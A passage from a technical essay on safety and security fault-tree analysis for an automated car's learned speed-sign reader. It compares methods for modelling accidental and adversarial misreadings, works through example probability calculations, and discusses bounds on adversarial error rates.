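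1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹) × (1 − 10⁻⁷) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷.

For the likelihood, he divides each rating by the top of the scale and applies the ordinary rule for an OR gate, as if the results were probabilities. He then multiplies by 3 to return to the scale and rounds up:

3 × [1 − (1 − 1/3)³] ≈ 2.1, which becomes 3.

The top event's rating is thus (1.01 × 10⁻⁷, 3). Three attacks of low likelihood have produced a high one.

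Steiner also gives a simpler rule for OR gates, which takes the highest likelihood among the inputs. Under this rule, the top event gets a likelihood of 1 instead of 3. The rule assumes that a single attacker chooses the most promising path, so its result can be too low if several people attack or one person tries several paths. Steiner acknowledges that the other rule tends to give results that are too high on short scales, and suggests calculating both to see the possible range, which in his example covers the entire scale.

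Part of the discrepancy comes from counting one obstacle twice. Both network attacks require the attacker to get credentials, so they are not separate chances of success. If the analyst applies Steiner's rules gate by gate instead of to the list of cut sets, this step enters the calculation once. The two network attacks together then have a likelihood of 1, and combining them with the attack on the sensor gives

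3 × [1 − (1 − 1/3)²] ≈ 1.7, which becomes 2.

The same ratings can therefore give a result of low, medium or high, depending on the rule and the order of calculation. A longer scale helps somewhat. With ten levels, three attacks with the lowest rating would still combine to 3, but out of 10.

About 99% of the probability in the pair comes from the mixed cut set, which cannot occur without an attack. The attack has no probability, so the calculation leaves it out, which has the same effect as assuming that the attack is certain. Steiner accepts this for a mixed cut set because the result is an upper bound. But the calculation also leaves out the two network attacks altogether, so the total for the top event could be too low or too high.

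The car shows how large the distortion can be. An accidental misreading that the map check fails to correct has a probability of 0.00001 per sign. The corresponding mixed cut set consists of an adversarial input and a failure of the map check, and its rating would be (0.01, low). Adding the two probabilities gives 0.01001, about a thousand times the figure for accidents alone. With the invented attack figures from the start, however, the mixed cut set would have a probability of only

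0.000001 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.000000005.

The upper bound is two million times too high because attacks in the example are rare and the map check fails fairly often. An analyst estimating how often the car will speed should exclude the bound for the mixed cut set from the total.

The pairs are more useful for ranking cut sets. One cut set ranks above another if it is higher on one rating and at least as high on the other. If one has the higher probability and the other the higher likelihood, Steiner leaves the order undefined, and the analyst must decide which rating takes priority.

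The three kinds of cut set are useful even without ratings. Steiner recommends eliminating cut sets that consist only of attacks, since nothing inside the system limits how often they happen, and attack tools tend to become cheaper. Adding a countermeasure whose failure is a safety event turns such a set into a mixed one. The car's map check does this, because a successful sticker then causes the top event only if the map check also fails. But the check protects little if the attacker can find out which signs are missing from the map and put stickers on those.

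### Attack-fault trees

*Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (Kumar and Stoelinga, 2017) presents attack-fault trees, in which each leaf is either a component failure or an attack step. No leaf type covers an event that can happen either way, so the misreading needs one leaf of each type under an OR gate.

The distinction between accident and attack mostly disappears above the leaves. André and colleagues call a leaf or gate "disrupted" if the failure has happened or the attack has worked, and an ordinary gate passes a disruption upwards whatever its cause. A few gates are more restrictive. The SPARE gate, in which backups take over from a failed part one after another, accepts only component failures. The SAND gate, or sequential AND, is for attack steps that must succeed in a fixed order.

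Another gate, the functional dependency gate, could help model the roadworks in the car example. It has a trigger event and several dependent events, which all happen as soon as the trigger does. André and colleagues give the example of a power failure that disables both an alarm and the security cameras. A temporary road sign could similarly trigger both a misreading and a failure of the map check. However, the gate would make every temporary sign cause a misreading, and the reader gets some of them right.

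Kumar's version can describe an attacker by skills and resources as well as by the chance of success. Kolb and colleagues report that it translates the tree into a model of randomly timed events and estimates how long attacks take, what they cost and how likely they are. An analyst can then look for the most likely attack within a given budget.

André and colleagues handle missing data differently, by replacing the probabilities of both types of leaf with times and costs, any of which can remain unknown. Software then calculates which values would make a successful attack possible. For the car, an analyst could leave the price of the stickers unknown and find the highest price that a vandal with €50 could afford. To keep the analysis manageable, André and colleagues allow each leaf to feed only one gate, so this version cannot directly represent a repeated event, such as the failure of a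 power supply shared by two processors.

Attack-fault trees are still in use. Pekaric, Raschke and colleagues (2026) describe them as a powerful tool for exploring how safety and security affect each other.

| Method | How an analyst draws the misreading | Main numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack trees under fault-tree leaves | A fault-tree leaf becomes the goal of an attack tree | Probabilities for accidents and attacks |
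| Failure-attack-countermeasure graph | An OR gate joins a failure to an attack tree, with countermeasures on either side | None in the original publication |
| Steiner's component fault tree | An OR gate joins the original branch to a port, which leads to an attacker component | Probabilities for accidents, likelihoods for attacks |
| Attack-fault tree | An OR gate joins a component failure to an attack step | Probabilities, times and costs |

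### What the survey found missing

The fourteen methods combine existing gates and leaves from safety and security. Kolb and colleagues conclude that none introduces a construct specifically for interactions between the two. They also found no new measure of how strongly safety and security affect each other, and most of the published examples were small.

The survey distinguishes four relations between two events. They can be independent, one can cause the other, they can reinforce each other, or they can conflict. In a tree, events that reinforce each other always appear in the same cut sets. The standard example of conflict is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people inside during a fire.

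Kolb and colleagues discuss merging failures and attacks in component fault trees. They ask whether it really matters which of the two caused a disruption, and an analyst who doesn't distinguish them can keep using all the existing software. But that analyst can no longer study interactions and trade-offs between safety and security. For instance, updating the car's map over the internet would make accidental speeding rarer but would also give attackers a way to change the map. If a single leaf covers every failure of the map check, the analyst sees only the net effect.

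This criticism applies more to Steiner's diagrams than to his calculations. His gates combine both kinds of event in the same way, but he labels the security events, rates them on their own scale and sorts the cut sets by kind. An analyst using his method can therefore still see which failures require an attacker.

None of the survey's four relations quite describes the two leaves under a misreading. Snow on one sign does not make stickers on another more likely, so the two events can be independent in the usual sense. But their probabilities both depend on the same error set, and retraining the reader may change both. An engineer who discovers that the reader is worse than expected in shadow has reason to reconsider both probabilities. An analyst using an ordinary fault tree has to remember this connection, but could represent it in a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditional probabilities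 that the survey also covers, by connecting both leaves to a common cause.

### Learned components in published safety models

Aviation shows why engineers want a probability for a learned component. Aircraft designers normally set numerical failure targets only for hardware. For software, they follow a development process that is stricter when a failure would be more serious. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expects regulators to require both a numerical target and such a process for learned components, and proposes a way to derive the target from a fault tree.

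Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. A neural network looks for the signs in images from a forward-facing camera. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots should also be watching, so the target is at most one loss per thousand flight hours. An earlier fault tree of the system allotted part of this target to signs that the network misses, and limited these misses to 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai halves the limit to 2 × 10⁻⁴ because an aircraft is assumed to meet two such signs on an average flight.

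Pai defines the failure probability of a trained model in the same way as the natural error rate λ, but sums over separate inputs instead of integrating. This probability therefore covers attacks only to the extent that the assumed mix of inputs includes the images attackers would produce. A number measured on ordinary taxiways doesn't support a leaf label as broad as "the detector misses a sign". A label such as "the detector misses an unaltered sign" would match the evidence better.

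The system collects the results for twelve images and confirms a sign if the network has detected it in enough of them. If one detection were enough and errors on different images were independent, a network that missed the sign in half of all images would miss it in all twelve only once in 4,096 cases. But a sticker or snow stays on the sign for all twelve images, so an analyst who represents them as twelve independent leaves would underestimate the probability that either cause makes the system miss the sign. The underestimate could be especially large if an attacker designs the sticker to work from every distance.

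*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) models a component much closer to the car's sign reader. In the simulation, automated vehicles follow a human-driven lead vehicle and adjust their speed to the signs they recognise. The safety model is a Bayesian network instead of a tree, and updates its risk estimate while the vehicles are moving.

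The network receives the sign reader's label and a separate signal about whether the label is trustworthy. A monitor called SafeML produces this signal. For each of the image's red, green and blue channels, it measures how far the image's statistics are from those of the training data, then calculates what share of random resamples give a distance at least as large. If the smallest of the three shares is 0.01 or less, SafeML flags the image as out-of-distribution.

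The most serious of the model's six system states, "Critical ML Failure", covers both accident and attack. Its description attributes unreliable perception to "OOD or adversarial input" (OOD means out-of-distribution). The recommended action for both is a fallback, such as a limited form of adaptive cruise control. Merging the causes makes sense for this purpose, because a vehicle whose sign reader is unreliable needs to respond before anyone has time to investigate.

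However, the monitor may not detect both causes equally well. It checks for unusual statistics, and an attacker can choose an image with ordinary ones. The faded 30 sign on the country road might resemble many training images closely enough to pass the monitor's check, even if somebody deliberately sent the car towards it.

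## Should the event be one leaf or two?

A car that only has to switch to a fallback can treat snow and stickers alike, but an analyst estimating how often the car will speed may have to separate them. The safeguards above the misreading in the tree may catch misreadings from one cause more often than from the other. The car's only such safeguard is the map check, and C is the event that this check fails to correct a misreading.

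### Three ways to draw the misreading

The simplest tree has a single leaf M, "the reader reports too high a limit", whatever the cause. A tree with two leaves uses an OR gate to join N, a natural misreading, and A, a misreading caused by an attack.

An analyst can also separate the weakness from its triggers. Let V be the weakness, such as a reader that fails on slanting shadows. In this tree only, N and A stand for the triggers alone: the sun casts such a shadow, or somebody casts it with cardboard. The misreading occurs if

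V AND (N OR A) = (V AND N) OR (V AND A).

The two sides are equal because both are false when V is absent and both reduce to "N OR A" when V is present.

| Tree | The car speeds if | Minimal cut sets |
|---|---|---|
| Merged leaf | M AND C | {M, C} |
| Two leaves | (N OR A) AND C | {N, C}, {A, C} |
| Shared weakness | V AND (N OR A) AND C | {V, N, C}, {V, A, C} |

In the shared-weakness tree, V belongs to every cut set. If engineers remove it by retraining, the analyst changes one leaf instead of two.

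The formula holds only if both triggers exploit the same part of the error set. Suppose the sun exploits a weakness for shadows, V₁, while the attacker uses stickers that exploit a different weakness, V₂. The misreading then occurs if

(V₁ AND N) OR (V₂ AND A),

and there is no common factor to take out. If retraining on shadowed signs removes V₁, a tree with a single V would wrongly rule out the stickers as well. Kindermans and Staats found that adversarial errors resembled ordinary ones mainly when the attacker had to use natural-looking images. A shared V is therefore easier to defend for cardboard shadows than for computed patterns.

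The same tree can also represent an error that is part attack and part accident. For example, an attacker may poison a model so that a certain sticker triggers an error, and a town's inspection sticker may happen to match it. The tree joins the planted weakness and the natural trigger with an AND gate. Two plain leaves, one for accident and one for attack, offer no obvious place for this case.

Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, draw a similar fault tree for an automated vehicle that detects objects with two sensors. In it, circumstances such as dense traffic activate an insufficiency in a sensor. When they redraw the system as a Bayesian network, they leave out the nodes for active insufficiencies because they consider these aids to calculation, not real causes. An analyst could object to V in the same way.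 For one trained reader, V is either true or false, so any probability given to it reflects the analyst's uncertainty. The node is still useful if engineers can act on the weakness itself, for example by retraining.

### When the attacker defeats the map check

From here on, N and A again stand for complete misreadings. In the invented figures, somebody attacks one sign in a million and half of the attacks succeed, so the probability of A is 0.000001 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per sign.

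Suppose the attacker gets a copy of the stored map and puts stickers only on signs missing from the map. The map check then fails after every successful attack, but still after only 1 in 100 natural misreadings. Suppose also that engineers retrain the sign reader on snow and low sun, which cuts natural misreadings from 1 in 1,000 signs to 1 in 100,000 and leaves the attack success rate unchanged.

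An analyst with a merged leaf adds the two causes and multiplies by the usual failure probability of the map check:

(10⁻⁵ + 5 × 10⁻⁷) × 0.01 = 1.05 × 10⁻⁷.

With separate branches, only the natural misreadings have to get past the check:

10⁻⁵ × 0.01 + 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 6 × 10⁻⁷.

The correct figure is almost six times the merged one. For the fleet of five thousand cars, each passing twenty signs a day, the merged leaf gives one case of speeding about every 95 days, and the separate branches give one every 17 days. Both sums ignore the negligible chance of a natural misreading and a successful attack at the same sign.

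| | Merged leaf | Separate branches |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1.0005 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.05 × 10⁻⁵ |
| After retraining | 1.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |

Before the retraining, the merged leaf was only about 5% too low. The error became serious when the reader improved, because natural misreadings no longer far outnumbered the attacks. An analyst using the merged leaf would report a 95-fold improvement when the real one is about 17-fold.

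The analyst could keep the merged leaf by changing the map check's failure probability. After retraining, the check fails on 6 × 10⁻⁷ out of 1.05 × 10⁻⁵ misreadings, or 5.7%, so multiplying by 0.057 instead of 0.01 gives the right answer. But the same calculation for the period before retraining gives 1.05%, so the check would seem to have become about five times worse although nobody had changed it. The probability would depend on the mixture of causes, and the analyst would have to recalculate it whenever either cause became more or less common.

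Now suppose that the attacker cannot tell which signs the map lacks, so that the check fails on 1% of misreadings from either cause. Separate branches then give

10⁻⁵ × 0.01 + 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.01 = 1.05 × 10⁻⁷,

which is exactly the merged result, and merging loses nothing.

*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) uses the term "module" for a part of a tree that connects to the rest only through its own top node. Software can analyse a module separately, then replace it with a leaf that holds the result. The OR gate over N and A is a module if neither leaf affects anything else in the tree, but not if the attacker's choice of signs also determines whether the map check works.

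The size of the possible error follows from the same example. Write c(N) and c(A) for the probability that the map check fails after a natural misreading and after an attack. If the analyst uses c(N) for a merged leaf, the result is too low by

P(A) × (c(A) − c(N)).

Since c(A) cannot exceed 1, the shortfall is at most P(A). Even an analyst who knows nothing about how attackers might deal with the map check can say that the shortfall from merging is at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ per sign.

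### A rate per sign and a rate per attempt

All of these sums depend on the attempt frequency, which is the least certain number in the example. Test drives give a natural error rate per sign, and experiments with stickers give a success rate per attempt. Adding 0.001 to 0.5 gives 0.501, which is not the probability of anything. The analyst first has to multiply the success rate by the frequency f of attempts, so that both numbers refer to one sign:

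P(A) = f × 0.5.

Nobody can measure f on a test track, and it may change with fashion or when someone publishes a new trick. An analyst can instead calculate the value of f at which attacks would cause as much speeding as accidents do. That value is one sign in 500 with the original reader and an undefeated map check, and one in five million with the retrained reader and a defeated map check. An analyst might be confident that fewer than one sign in 500 is attacked but have no idea whether f is above or below one in five million.

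The analyst can also leave f out and assume that the attack takes place. The car then speeds in 50% of attempts if the attacker can defeat the map check, and in 0.5% otherwise. These numbers are useful for comparing defences, but they can't be added to an accident rate.

For software vulnerabilities, there is a published substitute for f. In *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026) build attack-fault trees for a drone using the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability within a year of its disclosure. They chose it partly because it doesn't require experts to profile possible attackers. It covers only catalogued software flaws, so there is no such score for a sticker on a road sign.

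Their example also uses a probability as a failure rate. A damaged rotor has a probability of 0.7 in the fault tree, but the file that goes to the analysis software lists 0.7 as a failure rate. A part that fails at a constant rate of 0.7 per hour has only a 50% chance of failing within the first hour. Pekaric and colleagues accept loose absolute values because they want to see how the result changes over time, but an analyst who has to meet a numerical target could not accept them.

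### Total or maximum

Even when both leaves have a probability per sign, safety and security analysts may disagree about how to evaluate the OR gate above them. A safety analyst normally wants the total probability, while a security analyst often takes the maximum. Budde and colleagues show a tree for which the total is 0.455 and the maximum is 0.35. An AND gate gives these figures, for example, if it joins a leaf of 0.7 to an OR gate over leaves of 0.5 and 0.3. The OR gate has a total of 0.65 and a maximum of 0.5, and multiplying each by 0.7 gives the two results.

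According to Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, the maximum is the probability of the most likely single attack, while the total is the sum of the probabilities of every combination of steps that succeeds, including combinations with more steps than necessary. In one of their examples, a thief can get a PIN by stealing a notebook (probability 0.07), or by both intercepting transactions (0.95) and breaking weak encryption (0.01). The maximum is 0.07, for stealing the notebook. The total is about 0.079, which would be the thief's chance of success only if the thief tried both routes.

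Taking the maximum makes no sense for a gate that joins an accident to an attack, because nobody chooses between them. Snow will cover signs whether or not a vandal is at work. Before the retraining, taking the maximum would remove the attacks from the car's tree. After the retraining, with the map check defeated, it would give 5 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 6 × 10⁻⁷.

The two rules can coexist in one tree if the analyst applies each where its assumption holds. Suppose a vandal can use stickers, which work 50% of the time, or cardboard, which works 40% of the time. If the vandal will pick one method, the attack branch gets the maximum, 0.5. The analyst then multiplies this by the attempt frequency and combines the result with the natural branch into a total.

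*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) uses a model of choices whose results depend partly on chance. The analyst must know which leaves are choices, and the paper lists the components that fail separately from the attack steps that somebody carries out. A single leaf for both accident and attack would not fit in either list.

The disagreement is usually less serious than a mistake about attempt frequency. An OR gate with two inputs has a total at most twice the maximum, and often much closer to it. In a fault tree for a failing seal in *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga, 2023), one branch has a probability of about 10⁻⁶ and the other about 3 × 10⁻¹², so the choice of rule hardly matters.

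### An event that feeds two gates

An analyst can split the misreading correctly and still get the wrong merged result. Suppose the tree places the attacker under both halves of the AND gate, since one attack causes the misreading and gets past the map check:

(N OR A) AND (C OR A).

A is now a repeated event. If the analyst works upwards with the ordinary rules and treats the two appearances of A as independent leaves, the result is about

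(1.05 × 10⁻⁵) × 0.0100005 ≈ 1.05 × 10⁻⁷.

This calculation in effect requires one attack to cause the misreading and a separate, equally rare attack to defeat the map check. But A alone satisfies both halves of the formula, so the formula simplifies to A OR (N AND C), which gives the correct 6 × 10⁻⁷.

In Ruijters and Stoelinga's extreme case, both inputs of an AND gate are the same event, and an analyst who treats them as independent gets p² instead of p. An analyst could make a similar mistake with a car that speeds only if two cameras running the same retrained reader both misread a sign. Two independent natural leaves give 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. If both cameras saw identical images, they would always fail together and the probability would be 10⁻⁵. Real cameras see slightly different images, so the probability is somewhere in between, but an analyst who claims 10⁻¹⁰ needs evidence that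 the cameras fail independently.

*Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2023) gives the example of an aircraft that fails if both of its engines fail. Each engine fails if its rotor fails, with probability 0.4, or if the single fuel tank is empty, with probability 0.3. Treating the tank as two independent leaves gives a failure probability of 0.58 for each engine and 0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.336 for the aircraft, but the correct probability for the aircraft is 0.412.

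A binary decision diagram avoids the error by asking about each basic event at most once on any path. It is a branching chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in 1 if the top event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. For the aircraft, the diagram might first ask whether the tank is empty. If so, the aircraft fails. If not, the diagram asks about one rotor and then, if that has failed, the other. As *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* (2024) explains, the analyst gives each "yes" branch the event's probability and each "no" branch the remainder. The probability of the top event is then the probability of ending at 1:

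0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.412.

For the car, the diagram could test A first, then N, then C. This counts the attack once and gives 6 × 10⁻⁷.

These diagrams can grow exponentially with the number of leaves, although Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues note that they are usually compact in practice. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg offers an alternative that works upwards through the tree but keeps each repeated event as a symbol until it can no longer meet itself. If L stands for the empty tank, each engine fails with probability 0.4 + 0.6L. Multiplying the two engines gives

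0.16 + 0.48L + 0.36L².

The method then applies the rule L² = L, because "the tank is empty and the tank is empty" means the tank is empty. That leaves 0.16 + 0.84L, which is 0.412 when L is 0.3. For trees with few repeated events, the method was considerably faster than a leading tool based on decision diagrams.

Cost calculations can go wrong in the same way. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues describe an attack that requires step a or b, and also step b or c, where a, b and c cost 3, 2 and 4. A bottom-up calculation counts b twice and gives a minimum cost of 4, twice the true figure, because the attacker pays for b only once. Counting b twice doesn't affect the required skill, since performing a step twice takes no more skill than performing it once.

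### The case for merging

A car doing 80 past a school is equally dangerous whether an accident or an attack caused the misreading. If the analyst only wants to know whether the brakes or the map check can deal with misreadings well enough, the cause may not matter. The analyst can also keep using existing software, as Kolb and colleagues note.

Splitting also creates work. If an AND gate has three leaves and the analyst splits each into an accident and an attack, one cut set becomes eight. Ten such leaves would produce 1,024. Most of the new cut sets might describe improbable mixtures of accidents and attacks that nobody will examine.

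The lack of data is a stronger reason to keep M as one leaf. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues list the difficulty of collecting suitable data as a limitation of fault trees in general, even those without attacks. A company that logs every misreading in its fleet can estimate the probability of M directly, without knowing how often attackers use stickers. Splitting M replaces that one measured number with two, one of which is likely to be a guess. Steiner's pairs of probabilities and likelihoods avoid the guess but don't produce a single total.

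However, the log supports the merged leaf less well than it seems to. Before retraining, nearly all the logged misreadings would be natural, so the company would have measured N and labelled it M. If attacks then became a hundred times more common, a million signs would produce about fifty successful attacks alongside a thousand natural misreadings, and the total would rise by only 5%. Ordinary variation in the weather could easily hide this.

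Analysts may also ignore attacks that need several accidents to succeed, but an attacker who can choose the sign, the weather or the moment may wait until those accidents have happened. Kolb and colleagues cite an argument from the original work on component fault trees with attacks that an attack is very unlikely to cause harm if every cut set containing it also needs several independent, improbable failures. They reply that this is true of any event, accidental or not. The argument also assumes independence, which does not hold if the attacker waits for the failures.

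### The case for splitting

The two causes may call for different defences. *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) adds defences as another type of leaf, which can act against attacks, faults or both. Its query language lets an analyst set some events to true or false and then ask about the rest. One of the paper's questions is whether a cyberattack alone is enough to make a system fail or whether faults must also occur. An analyst can answer this only if accident and attack are separate leaves. For the car, an attack alone is enough if the attacker can pick signs missing from the map. Otherwise, the map check must fail too.

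Separate leaves can be useful even without probabilities. Soltani and colleagues apply their method to Gridshield, which protects a power grid by limiting how fast electric cars charge. They assign no numbers to the risks in their tree, yet they conclude from it that a large-scale attack is unlikely without help from an insider.

With numbers, separate leaves also show where an improvement would help most. Gansch and colleagues discuss a measure called risk reduction worth, which is the probability of the top event divided by what it would be if a given event never happened. For the car with a defeated map check, the values are:

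| Event | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Natural misreading, N | 21 | 1.2 |
| Misreading caused by an attack, A | 1.05 | 6 |
| Any misreading, M | Infinite | Infinite |

Before retraining, preventing natural misreadings would bring nearly all the benefit. Afterwards, more training on snow and low sun would achieve little, and the engineers should turn to the stickers. The value for M is infinite in both columns because the car never speeds without a misreading, so that value doesn't help the engineers decide what to do next.

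The evidence for accidents and the evidence for attacks also change at different speeds. In the toolchain by Pekaric and colleagues, a safety expert draws the fault tree by hand and marks the events that an attacker could also cause. Software generates the attack trees from databases of known vulnerabilities and regenerates them whenever the drone's components change. Patching a component removes it from the attack trees but doesn't change how likely the rotor is to break. If the leaves were merged, someone would have to work out after every patch how much of each leaf's number had been due to attacks.

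Splitting a leaf can also introduce mistakes. In the simplified fault tree for the drone, lost messages are a basic event with a probability of 0.5. To illustrate how to attach an attack tree, Pekaric and colleagues replace this event with a flooding attack that has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, leaving no accidental cause of lost messages. By the ordinary rules, the probability that the drone crashes into a person then falls from 0.88 to 0.78, even though the analyst has added an attacker. Their fuller version restores a poor connection as a cause alongside the attack. An analyst who splits a leaf should check that the tree still accounts for the original probability.

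Accidents and attacks may also cluster differently. If one sign passage in a million is under attack, the fleet meets an attack once in ten days on average. But a sticker stays on a sign until someone removes it, so many cars may pass it. Suppose a hundred of the fleet's cars pass each altered sign in that time. The fleet would encounter a new altered sign only about once in three years, and about fifty cars would speed past it. The average number of attacked passages is the same, but a tree that treats every passage as independent would put the probability of fifty cars speeding at one place near zero. Snowfall can also cause clusters, though it affects many signs at once and drivers can see it coming.

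Drawing a common cause as its own event does not always remove dependence, although Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg relies on this step to justify treating all leaves as independent. In the perception system that Gansch and colleagues analyse, dense traffic hampers one sensor directly and also hides objects from the other. Their fault tree treats traffic and hidden objects as independent and gives dense traffic an infinite risk reduction worth. Their Bayesian network, which includes the connection and allows for imperfect gates, gives 3.59. The data are illustrative, not from a real vehicle. Bayesian networks generalise fault trees, as *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* notes, so an analyst can move to one and keep the tree's logic.

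### A rule and a trial

The calculations suggest that an analyst can merge the accident and the attack into one leaf if the safeguards above them stop both equally often, neither affects any other part of the tree, and nobody will need to change or question either one's number separately. Otherwise they should stay separate leaves. If both causes depend on a weakness that engineers can remove, that weakness should be a single event with the triggers beside it.

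The rule favours splitting because an analyst can always calculate P(M) from P(N) and P(A), but cannot recover those two probabilities from P(M). Software can merge the two leaves for a particular calculation without changing the original tree.

An analyst who is unsure whether the safeguards work equally well against both causes may be able to decide by adding P(A) to the merged result, which can be too low by at most that amount. Suppose the retrained car must speed at no more than one sign in a million. The merged leaf gives 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, and adding P(A) brings it to 6.05 × 10⁻⁷, which still meets the target. For this decision, the analyst can merge the leaves without knowing how well the map check works against attackers. If the target were one in five million, the merged figure would meet it but the worst case would not, so the analyst would have to investigate the attack branch. This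 method depends on the estimate of f, because if attacks were ten times as frequent as assumed, P(A) alone would exceed one in a million.

Applied to the versions of the car discussed so far, the rule gives these results:

| Situation | What the analyst should draw |
|---|---|
| One estimate of speeding, with a map check equally good against both causes | One leaf |
| The attacker picks signs that the map lacks | Two leaves, with the attack bypassing the map check |
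| Sun and cardboard exploit the same weakness for shadows | One weakness with two triggers |
| Sun exploits a weakness for shadows, stickers a different one | Two weaknesses, each with its own trigger |
| Two cameras run the same reader | One weakness that feeds both cameras |

The faded 30 sign on the country road is a harder case, because the same image can belong to either leaf. Cars that pass the sign by chance contribute to N, at a rate the analyst can estimate from a test drive. Cars that somebody deliberately sends there contribute to A, and their number depends on how many people know about the sign. Both misreadings need the same weakness, so the analyst should draw that weakness once, with "a car passes by chance" and "somebody sends a car past" as its triggers. Repainting the sign prevents both misreadings. Keeping its location secret affects only the second trigger, so it wouldn't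 protect a driver who takes that road to work.

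## Does a low natural error rate limit what an attacker can do?

The sign reader misreads the faded 30 sign even when nobody has tampered with it, so an attacker who knows this can cause an error by leaving the image unchanged. Natural errors therefore set a minimum for what attackers can achieve. To conclude that a reader with very few natural errors is hard to fool, an analyst filling in the attack leaf would need a maximum, which ordinary road tests cannot supply. Tests with random noise can supply one, but only for small alterations to the image and only if engineers change how the reader works.

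### A floor without a ceiling

As before, E is the error set, and A(x) holds every image that the attacker could put in place of the image x. If the attacker may also do nothing, A(x) includes x itself. Every x that already lies in E then counts as a success for the attacker, so

P(A(x) ∩ E ≠ ∅) ≥ P(x ∈ E) = λ.

The left side is the worst-case error rate, which only the best possible attacker would reach. The right side is the natural error rate.

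For attackers who can move an input by at most a distance ε, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the worst-case rate into two parts:

worst-case error = natural error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the probability that the classifier gets an input right but would change its answer somewhere within ε of it. A low natural error rate does not keep it small. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the right label alternates between strips of width ε. A classifier that has learned every strip has a natural error rate of 0%. But every input is within ε of a strip with the other label, so the attacker always succeeds and the worst-case error rate is 100%. A classifier that gives every input the same label has natural and worst-case error rates of 50%.

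Moving an input into the next strip may change its correct label, in which case reporting the new label is not an error. For example, if someone repaints a 30 sign as a perfect 80, a sign reader that reports 80 has not misread it. But a slanting shadow leaves the speed limit unchanged, so a reader that reports a different limit because of the shadow has made an error.

The inequality also requires both rates to refer to the same mix of inputs, and small differences can matter. Ford and colleagues found that a classifier was 57% accurate on photographs with heavy random noise but 10% accurate on the same noisy photographs saved with JPEG compression, although people can hardly see the difference. An engineer who measures λ on uncompressed images therefore cannot use it as a lower bound for a car that compresses them.

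Both rates must also count the same outputs as wrong. If λ covers every reading that is too high but the attacker needs a reading of 80, the floor is only the rate at which signs are naturally misread as 80. Finally, the attacker must be able to choose whether to alter each input. Someone who always adds a sticker could accidentally prevent a misreading that would otherwise have occurred, so such an attack can have a success rate below λ.

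In the invented example, the lower bound on the attack success rate is 0.001, while the assumed rate is 0.5. Attacks are attempted on one sign in a million, so the probability of the attack leaf is at least 10⁻⁹ per sign. This bound is 500 times lower than the figure in the tree.

### Repeated attempts

The floor assumes that the attacker has to work with whatever image happens to appear on the road. An attacker who can choose the sign needs only one known error, and can search for one by trial and error.

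If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

For p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Someone who owns a copy of the sign reader could photograph a thousand ordinary signs, run the pictures through it at home, where nobody else would see the failed attempts, and probably find one that it misreads. About three thousand signs would raise the chance to 95%.

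If all thousand photographs showed the same sign in the same light, the attempts would be far from independent. The sign reader would get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong, so the chance of finding an error would stay close to 0.1%. If the attacker took ten near-identical photographs of each of a hundred signs, the chance would be about 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. If no two attempts could both succeed, the probabilities would add up to 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, or 100%. An analyst who knows nothing about the dependence can therefore say only that the probability is between 0.1% and 100%.

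Attackers can also learn from their failures, which the formula does not account for. An attacker who notices that the reader's confidence drops as shadows lengthen will try in the evening, which raises p. The defender can reduce N by limiting the number of queries. Gilmer and colleagues note that attacker and defender may take turns repeatedly. A manufacturer that retrains the reader between attempts also changes p.

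### Errors in random noise

In trial and error, each image is a separate chance to find an error. Ford and colleagues instead use random tests to estimate how far an image is from its nearest error. They take an image that the classifier gets right and make copies with added Gaussian noise, which shifts each of the image's numbers by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. The share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong is μ.

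For a linear classifier, μ determines the distance exactly. The boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, so the error set is everything on the far side of a wall. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the wall can carry the image across. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many numbers the image contains. If the wall is at distance d, then μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for d gives

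d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose that μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, on a scale where each number runs from 0 to 1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy is much further away, at σ√3072 ≈ 5.5. Most of the noise is in directions that do not bring the image closer to the error, so an attacker who moves the image straight towards it needs a much smaller change. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of only 0.17, which is less than the distance to the error, and the attacker would not have this advantage.

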